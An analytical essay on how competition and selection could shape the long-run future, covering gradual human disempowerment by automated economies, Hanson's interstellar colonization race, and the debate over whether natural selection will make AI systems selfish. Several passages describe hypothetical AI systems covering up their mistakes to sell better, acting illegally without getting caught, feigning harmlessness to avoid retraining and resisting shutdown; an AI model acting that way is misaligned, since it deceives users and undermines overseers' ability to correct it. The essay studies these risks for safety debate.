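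The auditing argument works best for skills that an inspector can measure. It is weaker for behavior in unforeseen situations, unless auditors understand minds well enough to predict it. Play may also have uses besides advertising. Children practice skills when they build dens, and scientists sometimes discover things by following a hunch for fun. A certificate can't replace either benefit, although competition would then preserve only as much play as justified the resources it used.

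### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake. Rivals might outcompete them by driving them to extinction or, in a milder sense, by leaving them with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

Suppose the eudaemonic agents and the fitness-maximizers each start with half of all wealth. The fitness-maximizers' wealth grows by 5% a year, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 4% because they spend something on pleasure. After 300 years the eudaemonic agents own about 5% of the total, but they are nearly 130,000 times as rich as they were. Though someone who mainly wants good lives to continue would find little to regret in this, Bostrom considers it a disaster because the other 95% could have supported many more such lives. He compares the fitness-maximizers to a fire that consumes resources the eudaemonic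 agents could have put to better use.

He also thinks the richer group might rob the poorer one. But even open conflict wouldn't necessarily eliminate the eudaemonic agents, because intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for soil, can form alliances. Mind-scanning might let them prove that they will never change sides, and eudaemonic agents who joined the winning coalition on those terms would be safe afterward.

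### Companies that run without people

Organizations can also hand over one function after another. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario that begins with technology firms selling software for making business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so more companies buy the software. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired all their workers with very generous packages and replaced them with software and robots.

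Few people object at first, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. For the same reason, lawyers cannot show the harm to consumers that antitrust cases require. Regulators lose track of the transactions, and company boards can't tell whether the software still serves human interests. By the time everyone agrees that it doesn't, people depend on the web too much to shut it down. Its operations gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

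Critch also tells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that automate themselves to keep up, but the ending stays the same. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that keeps its course despite disturbances, whoever carries out each step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people take the lead, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. In the production web, competition keeps companies on course toward full automation, which makes that outcome an attractor. Much of the change happens by imitation, since most companies fear bankruptcy and buy the software before it happens.

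The weak point is that the companies' owners need oxygen. Software that served them faithfully would warn them that it was being depleted and help them negotiate with other companies facing the same problem. Critch's companies lack such software and pursue opaque goals left over from training that rewarded productive business practices.

A milder failure can happen even with obedient software. Suppose one board reviews its automated chief executive's plans every week and a rival board does so once a year. The first company loses deals while waiting for reviews, so its directors meet less often, even though both boards would prefer that everyone slowed down. The software follows its instructions, but competition has made the instructions worse. This explains how boards could lose track of their companies, but not why they would still do nothing when the air was running out.

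### Economies, cultures and states that need nobody

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labor. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even the worst ideologies have had limits, because an ideology that destroys its followers loses the people who spread it. If AI systems did the work, staffed the security forces and passed on the ideas, these protections would weaken even if no AI system planned to seize power.

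Kulveit and colleagues draw their most useful historical evidence from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and tend to respond less to everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, roughly as Bostrom distinguishes a shrinking share from extinction.

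| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay rich, but most activity serves AI operations | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
| Culture | Human art thrives in a small niche | AI systems spread ideas that people can't follow or that harm them |
| State | People still vote, but officials rely on AI advice they can't check | The government treats human involvement as a risk and removes it |

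The three domains affect each other. If AI takes most jobs and a government taxes the profits to support everyone, citizens have an income, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also pay for lobbying and advertising that promote replacing more. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

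### Who would own the machines

The oil states also suggest an objection, since their rulers have plenty of power even if their citizens do not. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that workers would lose their wages, but someone would still own the AI systems and factories and receive the income. If AI systems earned wages at all, competition might push those wages down to the cost of computing, as in Hanson's economy, and human owners would get nearly everything else. Competition doesn't force anyone to give property to an AI system. An owner can let it run a business with no supervision and still keep the profits.

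On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people. Scientific American expects the same from companies that people own and machines run, and points out that this could happen even if only the owners, and not the AI, want to dominate others. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would keep competing until they had lost everything. If developers had solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably did what people intended, those leaders could get honest warnings and would have few rivals to negotiate with. He guesses, without giving a calculation, that everyone losing power in such a world is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

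The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised the point about ownership with David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud answered that ordinary competition leads to a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly aligned with its owner. The paper mentions England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were human, so the example shows that owners can lose power to other owners, which is compatible with Davidson's view.

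A better reply from the paper's defenders is that formal power can outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But Parliament had to fight a civil war, and later help overthrow another king, to take that power from the crown. If AI systems had to take control from their owners in the same way, it would look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual drift.

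Davidson also tries to build the strongest case for the paper, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt AI products for particular markets. The systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve their users either. People who give them more freedom gain an advantage over others, while humanity as a whole loses control. These people come to believe they are doing the right thing, and choose AI systems that play down the long-term danger. People who insist on the truth start fewer AI companies, and their share of the wealth shrinks. In this scenario, selection acts on human beliefs, and nobody with an accurate view has enough influence to change course.

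Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organized opposition. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will push people aside could set off political conflict long before AI can do so. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. That is plausible for a shop that refuses to automate while a competitor automates, but a national law would bind both shops, and the pressure would then come from countries without such a law.

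## Hanson's race to colonize space, and Shulman's reply

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how space colonists would behave after a very long time without common rules. No government could enforce rules on colonists flying away from it at half the speed of light, the way a national government can stop two shops in its own country from racing each other.

Hanson wrote the paper partly for astronomers who search for other civilizations, many of whom relied on their own intuitions about what advanced societies would want. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, argued that warlike societies destroy themselves early, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle a galaxy. Hanson makes no assumption about what the founders want. He argues that if colonists differ and can act on their differences, those whose habits carried them outward fastest will eventually occupy the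 outer edge of settlement.

### Seeds, oases and no owners

In the model, space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and uses local material to grow into a colony. The colony then launches more seeds toward oases farther out. Dust, cosmic rays or breakdowns destroy many of these seeds on the way. Everyone has the same technology, which has stopped improving.

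Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so it goes to whoever lands first, and a colony that leaves a nearby star for later use can expect to lose it. A rule reserving a star would have to bind seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. By the time anyone farther back learned that a seed had broken the rule, its descendants would have moved on.

Suppose some settlers spend 10,000 years at each star building cities, while others stay only as long as it takes to launch new seeds. After a hundred hops, the city builders are roughly a million years behind and find all the best stars already colonized. They haven't lost a war, and they may live very well, but none of them are at the frontier. But a colony that put all its resources into one extremely fast seed would usually lose it, ending its lineage. The colonists who remain at the frontier are those whose lineages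 can sustain the highest average speed.

### The frontier condition

Hanson writes this as a maximization problem. In slightly simplified notation, colonists at the leading edge follow the plan that will

maximize x / T, subject to G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A) ≥ 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Distance a seed flies from one oasis to the next |
| T | Time from one landing to the next |
| v | Speed of a seed in flight |
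| T − x/v | Time a colony spends growing before it launches seeds |
| R(T − x/v) | Resources the colony has after that time, less the fixed cost of a launch facility |
| C | Cost of launching one more seed |
| A | Number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive, on average |
| G | Number of surviving seeds per colony, on average |

In other words, colonists spread outward at the highest average speed, including time spent at stops, that still lets each colony expect at least one of its seeds to survive. R divided by C is the number of seeds a colony launches, and dividing that by A gives the number expected to survive. Colonists can also choose a seed's speed and "hardness" (how well it withstands the flight), which both affect C and A.

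Suppose G were 2 at the frontier, so that each colony founded two more. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still expect a successor. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This works as long as G is above 1, so the frontier keeps speeding up until G falls to 1. If G fell any lower, the leaders would die out. At G = 1, a colony launches just enough seeds for one to survive, so deaths in flight cancel all the growth at the oasis.

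Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers. A colony's resources grow as exp(0.1s), where s is the number of years since landing, so they double about every seven years. Launching a seed costs e^10, or about 22,000 times what a new colony starts with. One survivor requires exp(0.01x) seeds, with x in light-years, and seeds fly at half the speed of light. Setting G to 1 gives

0.1s = 10 + 0.01x, so s = 100 + 0.1x and T = s + 2x = 100 + 2.1x.

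| Hop (light-years) | Years at the oasis | Years in flight | Average speed (fraction of light speed) | Seeds launched per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 200 | 0.32 | about 3 |
| 500 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.43 | about 150 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.45 | about 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 0.47 | about 485 million |

Longer hops have the advantage because every stop adds at least 100 years, the time a colony needs to gather the resources for a single seed. Losses rise steeply with distance, but colonies grow so fast that only ten more years of growth make up for each extra 100 light-years. The losses also fall unevenly across colonies. If each colony sends 22,000 seeds, and each seed has a one in 22,000 chance of success, about 37% of colonies leave no successor, while some leave two or more.

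A colony that waited seven more years before a 1,000-light-year hop could expect two successors instead of one. After 1,000 hops, its lineage would be almost 7,000 years late and three hops behind the leaders. Fitness at the frontier therefore depends on descendants arriving while there are still empty oases, and has little to do with how many descendants a colony leaves in total.

The example has no best hop length, because a longer hop is always slightly faster. Hanson proves that when the danger per light-year is constant, a best plan exists only if growth at the oasis is already slowing when the seeds leave. Real oases do run out, and if growth in the example stopped once a colony had e^15 (about 3.3 million) times its starting resources, the longest hop that a colony's resources could support would be 500 light-years, which would also be the best. Hanson infers that founders who already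 followed a frontier strategy would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here, which has mostly sped up over human history, had begun to slow.

The model also shows how a race could consume a lot of resources. If seeds die at a constant rate per light-year, halving that rate reduces the number needed to its square root. For a 1,000-light-year hop in the example, the number drops from about 22,000 to about 150, so a colony would gain by spending up to about 150 times as many resources on each tougher seed. Frontier colonists would even dismantle a planet if heavier shielding required it.

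### What the wave leaves behind

Most of the settled region would eventually lie far behind the frontier, and Hanson expects it to be quiet. Seeds land a little early or late, and these accidents add up, so each generation falls farther behind on average. Later arrivals find more oases occupied. They try poorer types of oasis, stay longer at each one and use more resources to find out which are still empty. But they descend from frontier colonists and still want what their ancestors wanted, so they try to catch up with the frontier and abandon any oasis that grows too slowly to help them do it.

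Hanson compares the process to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly unharmed. Colonists in a hurry would use little of a star's light or the gas in a thin cloud, because both take a long time to collect. They would leave a few oases untouched. Hanson offers this as a possible explanation for why the sky looks empty. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars found that local matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. This is surprising if long-settled civilizations surround most of them, but not if colonists passed through in a rush.

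The same observations fit the simpler theory that nobody has ever come this way, and Hanson grants that nothing in astronomy is puzzling if civilizations that spread between stars are extremely rare. But his theory also predicts a wall of fresh activity somewhere in the distance, a shortage of nearby resources that support fast growth, and perhaps some abandoned mines and launchers. He admits that he has barely considered slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave ignored. A second wave that started from the same place and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume in the same time.

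### The last chance to coordinate

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes the same race a million years from now and asks what could prevent it. A strong, stable central government might ensure that all colonists leaving Earth had nearly the same personality. Each colonist would guard against change in their neighbors, descendants and future selves. Colonization would then be slow if the standard personality preferred it that way.

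The crucial period begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, anyone who leaves without permission can expect richer pursuers with better ships. Once growth and innovation slow, the pursuers lose this advantage, and each year of delay makes it harder to influence the frontier. Hanson thinks that if enough colonists with varied enough personalities get far enough away, threats and rewards from the center will permanently stop working. Colonists could then coordinate only locally. Neighbors might form "threads" that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, and these threads would compete with one another.

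Hanson says his argument needs enough stability in personalities from one generation to the next, enough generations, and enough variety among colonists. These correspond to the heredity, generations and variants that any selection process requires. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He says he is neither praising this future nor warning against it, and he thinks frontier colonists, like poor ems, could find value and happiness in hard lives.

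The chapter also revises the picture of an empty interior. If launching seeds doesn't use up all the local capital, a few colonists can stop expanding and stay. Hanson argues that competition at the frontier selects against this only weakly. In his example, a colony that left behind a millionth of its resources would have to launch about five minutes later, and after 1,000 hops its lineage would be less than four days late. A few settlers at a few oases could then grow and repopulate the neighborhood, and they could hold it because an invasion would use up far more resources than it gained.

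Hanson concludes that the interior would be lively. Who lives there depends on which habits of staying behind happened to exist among the lineages at the frontier. He regards those habits as somewhat arbitrary, because selection at the frontier has little effect on them.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run future, argued in 2012 that if selection hardly affects what happens behind the frontier, colonists who care about good lives could deliberately decide what happens there. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and they create much less welfare, or even misery. If the Locusts took almost everything, little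 could be done about the waste, but an even split without waste would be half as good as a universe run entirely by Eudaimonians.

Shulman thinks the two sides would be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians can also race. They would delay consumption to stay competitive, expanding at close to top speed and spending resources on welfare only after they reached the most distant galaxies available. In Bostrom's example of growing at 4% a year against 5%, by contrast, the losing side spends on pleasure every year.

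The Eudaimonians' probes do have to carry instructions to create welfare later. But any such probe already needs an AI system to run it, along with star maps and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data. The extra instructions might add a billionth to that, and they could be as short as an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. The engines, factories and shielding would weigh far more than the data storage. Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 and arrive about four days later. Differences in the spacing of stars would matter much more.

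If space and its resources went on forever, even this penalty would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies more than a few billion light-years away recede too fast for anyone to reach. Selection can therefore act over only a limited number of generations.

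In a rough comparison of the two program variants, if the instructions made each seed require a trillionth more resources but didn't change its speed, the Locusts would need about nine trillion generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. But traveling 10 billion light-years in 1,000-light-year hops takes only ten million generations.

The plan also depends on colonists keeping a purpose for billions of years without acting on it. Animals could not do this, because selection would not preserve a trait that had no effect, and mutations would slowly ruin it. Shulman answers that error correction makes a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude less likely in digital copies. This addresses accidental changes, but it would help prevent a colony from deliberately editing its own goals only if the original instructions also forbade such edits.

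In the discussion that followed, Hanson agreed that a group controlling a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of whatever remains unburned. To do so, it must first compete as aggressively as everyone else and leave its oases alone until they are too far behind the frontier to matter. He said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone pointed out that building self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. Foresight is harder to build in, because someone has to write the instructions before the first launch.

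Another reader worried that if the probes were conscious and running out of energy felt like starving, the race might produce more misery than the eventual welfare could justify. In the worked example, about 22,000 seeds die for each one that lands. The reply in the discussion was that a probe consists mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so even very unhappy probes would count for little against whole star systems of happy people. This seems right if the Eudaimonians eventually get their star systems and those systems still have usable resources.

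### How much a race would burn

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep their share by copying the Locusts. If the Locusts take planets apart to gain speed, the Eudaimonians must do the same, and both end up with less. Shulman expects this to stop before everything is gone, because neither side gains by using up the last oases for speed when there are no empty ones left to colonize. How much would be gone by then depends on how many resources it takes to go faster.

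In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculates how fast a civilization could send probes if it could turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to power them, they travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Probes reach 0.87 of light speed with half the mass as fuel, 0.995 with 90%, and 0.99995 with 99%, but the last option yields only a fiftieth as many probes as the first.

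Adding fuel brings quickly shrinking gains in speed, but a small gain can still win a race. Over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe traveling at 0.99995 of light speed arrives about five million years before one traveling at 0.995. If nothing else limited speed, competitors would have a reason to keep adding fuel.

Sandberg expects other limits to apply first. At these speeds, even the thin gas between the stars strikes a probe like a particle beam. He estimates that at about 0.997 of light speed, the gas would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron. A long, thin probe could go faster, and a heavier one could carry more shielding, but at some point extra fuel stops helping. Even to reach a speed at which faint background radiation would start to produce new particles on impact, colonists would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide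 as the one that powers probes at 0.87 of light speed. The solar system alone could supply the slower launch. He concludes that powering the fastest feasible expansion would use a very small part of what that expansion could reach.

He also doubts that there would be many generations. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to other galaxies. In the worked example, a seed covers 100 light-years on average before something destroys it. If the danger were a thousand times smaller, a seed could cross 100,000 light-years, about the width of the Milky Way, with the same risk of loss as a 100-light-year hop in the example. A lineage might then settle a whole galaxy in one or two steps, which is too few for frontier habits to evolve. Colonists might still adopt those habits deliberately if they could see that a rival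 was about to do so.

When two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, Sandberg finds that the richer one wins. It sends the same probes to the same destinations and uses its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group needs surprise to win. In one example, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light-years away, which takes 240 years. The poorer group's probes would take 361 years to get there directly, but they can arrive after 214 if the group first gathers material from nearby stars. The richer group could have done the same, so it loses because of a planning mistake, not because it is richer. For Eudaimonians and Locusts, this suggests that starting resources would matter far more than a trillionth of extra cargo.

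Sandberg names exceptions to his reassuring result. Once everyone is flying at the speed limit, a group can still send more probes to improve its chances of arriving first or benefiting from a rival's breakdown, which could use up any amount of material. Bad ground rules could also cause losses if colonists leave before anyone fixes them. He expects resources to be worth vastly more in the far future, perhaps 10^30 times as much, so a rule that rewards using them early could waste nearly all their value even if the probes took few resources to build and launch.

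### Whether a careful side can copy a reckless one

In 2026 Wei Dai began an online discussion about "strategy-stealing", the idea that if one group finds a good way to gain long-run influence, others can copy it and keep their shares. Shulman's argument is an example. Dai objected that copying works reliably only when the total is fixed. He thinks space colonization is closer to a tragedy of the commons, in which each group's grab leaves less for everyone.

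He illustrated the waste with a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they have. If each player's share of the second galaxy equals their share of the total burned, each does best by burning half of their holdings. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they would have if neither had burned anything, but half of the first galaxy is gone.

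The result holds only if extra effort always helps. If a speed limit meant that burning more than 1% of a galaxy gained nothing, each player would burn 1% and stop. One participant thought this was the real situation, because a small fraction of the available resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed. Dai answered that a player at the speed limit could still send more colony ships, or warships to escort them. This is Sandberg's lottery-ticket exception, and nobody in the discussion calculated how large its effect would be.

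Another participant once thought that an uncoordinated race would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after looking into it put the chance of that at only about 30%. Hanson never calculates in his papers what fraction of the resources colonists would burn, despite the title of the first. The papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for example if colonists used most of the starlight during the race and left the stars to shine for billions of years afterward. Gaps between galaxies are a harder case than gaps between stars, since they may require more stops. This participant thought that a very wasteful race was still plausible and that nobody had a strong argument either way.

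Dai's other objection applies even if nobody burns anything. He describes a game in which two players, A and B, can't both win. The winner gets 3. A gets 2 if B wins, but B gets nothing if A wins, and neither gets anything if both are ruined. A moves first and can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same kind of button. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

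B would press if given the chance, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. Knowing this, A expects 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering at once, so A surrenders. No one takes a risk and nothing is wasted, but B gets the whole prize because B cares less about what is lost.

Eudaimonians who would prefer a universe of Locusts and a few happy colonies to an empty one are in A's position. They can match the Locusts' ships and speed, but they can't convincingly threaten, as the Locusts can, to destroy what they themselves most want to keep. The participant who expected little waste also expected negotiation to be easy, because few groups are likely to want expansion for its own sake. Dai replied that negotiation is easy in his game too, and the more careful player still loses.

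## The dispute over whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish

Hanson's colonists race through regions where nobody can enforce rules. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks selection could produce ruthless competitors much sooner, while people still build, buy and regulate AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to make theirs kind. Boudry and Friederich replied in 2024 that he had overlooked the people who decide which systems get copied. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took an intermediate position in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

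### Three premises

Hendrycks's argument comes down to three premises:

1. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition weakens safety measures, so people's intentions have less and less effect on which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish traits, and the forces that make animals kind to one another won't make AI systems kind to people.

The claim that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection is the easiest to accept. AI agents will differ because an army and an advertising agency want different things from them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that every new model adds to the variation that selection acts on. Inheritance doesn't require exact copying. A developer who trains a model from scratch still reuses the data, network designs and training methods that worked last time, and so do competitors who imitate the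 result.

Hendrycks supports the claim about competition with the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could master other games too, but nobody could tell from its network why it chose a move. Large language models then learned arithmetic, programming and instructions for making bombs without anyone deliberately teaching them. Developers accepted each loss of understanding because the new systems performed better. This history is good evidence that competition makes AI harder to understand, but weaker evidence that it makes AI selfish, since AlphaZero is no less obedient than Deep Blue despite being harder to inspect.

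Hendrycks also imagines companies that give their AI systems different limits. One company tells its system never to break the law, while a competitor tells an otherwise identical system not to get caught. The competitor's system has all the same options, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it earns more when it does, and the stricter company loses business. The advantage disappears if fines exceed the extra profits, so it depends on how well regulators enforce the law.

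Selection can also favor troublesome systems when nobody has given a bad instruction. A company might be able to switch off one system easily but rely on another for so many daily tasks that the business would stop without it. Managers looking for savings will then drop the first and keep the second, even though nobody designed either one to resist being switched off.

### A broad meaning of "selfish"

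Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The information might be its code, its trained network or habits that later systems imitate. The system need not intend this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that do it leave more descendants. In the same sense, Hendrycks says, an AI system that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word to systems that help people build smarter but less understandable successors, because people lose some control as a result.

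If "selfish" means spreading at some people's expense, then even tractors are selfish, because they multiplied at the expense of farmhands. Yet nobody worries that a tractor will resist being scrapped. The frightening part of Hendrycks's conclusion, that AI systems will deceive people and seek power, requires a narrower meaning, in which a selfish system works to keep itself or its kind going against the wishes of the people in charge of it. A system can spread at some people's expense without being selfish in that sense.

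Boudry and Friederich also argue that breeders' taste for floppy ears explains why cocker spaniels have them, so it adds nothing to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. Biologists often talk about genes as if they had strategies, and this does help to explain wild animals, because nobody picks their mates and enemies for them.

### Why kinship and favors might not protect people

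Natural selection often produces helpful behavior. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for neighbors that failed to feed, and sterile ants spend their lives raising a queen's offspring. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain this behavior and doubts that any of them would protect people from AI.

Help among relatives spreads under a condition that biologists call Hamilton's rule:

r × b > c

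Here b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. The term r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so a tendency to give up one offspring can spread if it gives a sibling more than two. Two exact copies of a program would have an r of 1, so a tendency to help each other could spread whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Between an AI system and a person, r is practically zero. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and wouldn't want AI systems to treat them as people treat cows. On this reasoning, kinship would make AI systems favor one another.

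Animals and people also help those who are likely to repay them or improve their reputation. But people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Hendrycks expects people to have just as little to offer AI systems once those systems can do everything better. Nor does he expect competition between groups to help. A group that cooperates may beat one that squabbles, but a group of AI systems that supported people would lose to a group that didn't, unless the people contributed something.

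Very intelligent systems might work out for themselves that they ought to treat people well. Hendrycks replies that this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that AI systems choose to follow them, and that people benefit when they do. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure in the world, for example, might decide that people take up too much space and energy.

The comparison with ravens leaves out that people currently decide which AI systems get copied, an influence ravens have never had over people. As long as people keep this control, a system that pleases them gains far more than it gives up by helping. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity can work while people still benefit AI systems. Reciprocity stops working only once people have lost control over copying, so its failure can't explain how they would lose that control.

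### Who decides which systems get copied

Boudry and Friederich base their reply on people's control over AI development. They accept that this development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that poodle breeding does too. In their view, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to show that selection is happening, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody controls the selection. He sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They answer that evolution occurs in both cases, but that the difference has an enormous effect on what evolves.

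Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A population can be more or less Darwinian depending on factors such as how accurately its members are copied and how much their success depends on luck. For AI, they think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. An aircraft designer who understands aerodynamics directs the supply of variants by trying only promising shapes. A dog breeder may wait for random mutations but still chooses which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think that directing selection in this way matters more than directing the supply of variants.

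Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they escape and breed on their own. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI clearly domesticated, because developers decide which systems to train, release and discard, and have good reason to discard the selfish ones. Their best argument against Hendrycks is that fierce competition alone doesn't make animals ruthless, since dogs compete for human homes and the meek ones often win.

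Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. The breeder's control protects other people only if the breeder wants to protect them, and an army that selects its AI systems for killing will get systems that are good at killing. Some dog breeds, such as the American Bully XL, can endanger even their owners.

### Dogs, aircraft and faults that buyers can't see

Breeders can select against biting because they notice bites. Hendrycks tells a story about a dog that jumped into the Seine in Paris in 1908 to save a drowning child and was given a steak. It kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people realized that it was pushing children into the river. People had complete control over the steaks, but they hadn't known how the children ended up in the water. The dog learned to do this within its own lifetime, but a breeder who kept only the puppies of the best rescuers could make the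 same mistake.

Buyers of AI products can be in a similar position. Take two AI bookkeepers that each make four mistakes per hundred entries. One reports all four, while the other reports one and covers up three. Customers who can't check the books see four mistakes from the honest product and one from its competitor, and most buy the competitor. Say covering up mistakes gives a product 10% more growth per sales cycle, and inspectors find and remove a fraction d of its copies in each cycle. It still gains on the honest product if

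1.10 × (1 − d) > 1, which means d < 1/11, or about 9%.

A person decides on every purchase here, yet concealment spreads unless inspectors catch at least one copy in eleven. *AI and Evolution* gives the example of a business that can deceive regulators without getting caught, and so has an edge over one that refuses on principle to commit fraud. Software inspectors have an advantage over dog inspectors because copies of a program are identical, so a single discovery might be enough to withdraw them all.

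In Boudry and Friederich's examples of markets that work, the faults are hard to miss. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about crashes and regulators investigated them. When the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

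Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both industries. A reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, while a general-purpose AI system could do damage in ways that nobody has thought of. Engineers also can't see how it reaches its answers. To this they reply that breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of heredity for thousands of years. The breeders' ignorance sometimes had bad results, such as new varieties of potato that turned out to be poisonous, but it didn't favor selfishness in the plants and animals they bred.

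Poison in a potato is a hidden fault that doesn't help sales, so it appears by accident, and farmers abandon the variety when people fall ill. But when an AI bookkeeper covers up its mistakes, it sells better, and customers spread the fault without knowing. Controlling which systems are copied is therefore not enough, because people can't reject traits they don't see. A bookkeeper that hides mistakes won't necessarily resist being replaced, though, so Hendrycks would still have to show that hidden resistance also raises sales.

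An AI system that understood how people selected it might also pretend to be harmless. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is nearly circular, since a system would pretend in order to survive only if it was already selfish. But a system might pretend in order to protect any goal that retraining would remove. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent reasons to survive and gain resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for it is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls this argument weak and speculative, and contrasts it with natural selection, which he considers a proven way of producing selfish creatures. The charge of circularity fails if he is wrong about instrumental convergence.

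### Evolvable AI and a new major transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 article in PNAS is about evolvable AI, which its abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines as AI whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The article's breeder scenario is much the same as Boudry and Friederich's domestication. For the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does the choosing, the article cites digital organisms that evolved into parasites in closed computer worlds.

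The article warns of a new "major transition" in evolution. Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used this term for a few events that made life more complex and changed how it stores and passes on information. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explains that in some of these events, selection begins to act on a new, higher-level unit. For example, single cells became parts of animals that reproduce as wholes.

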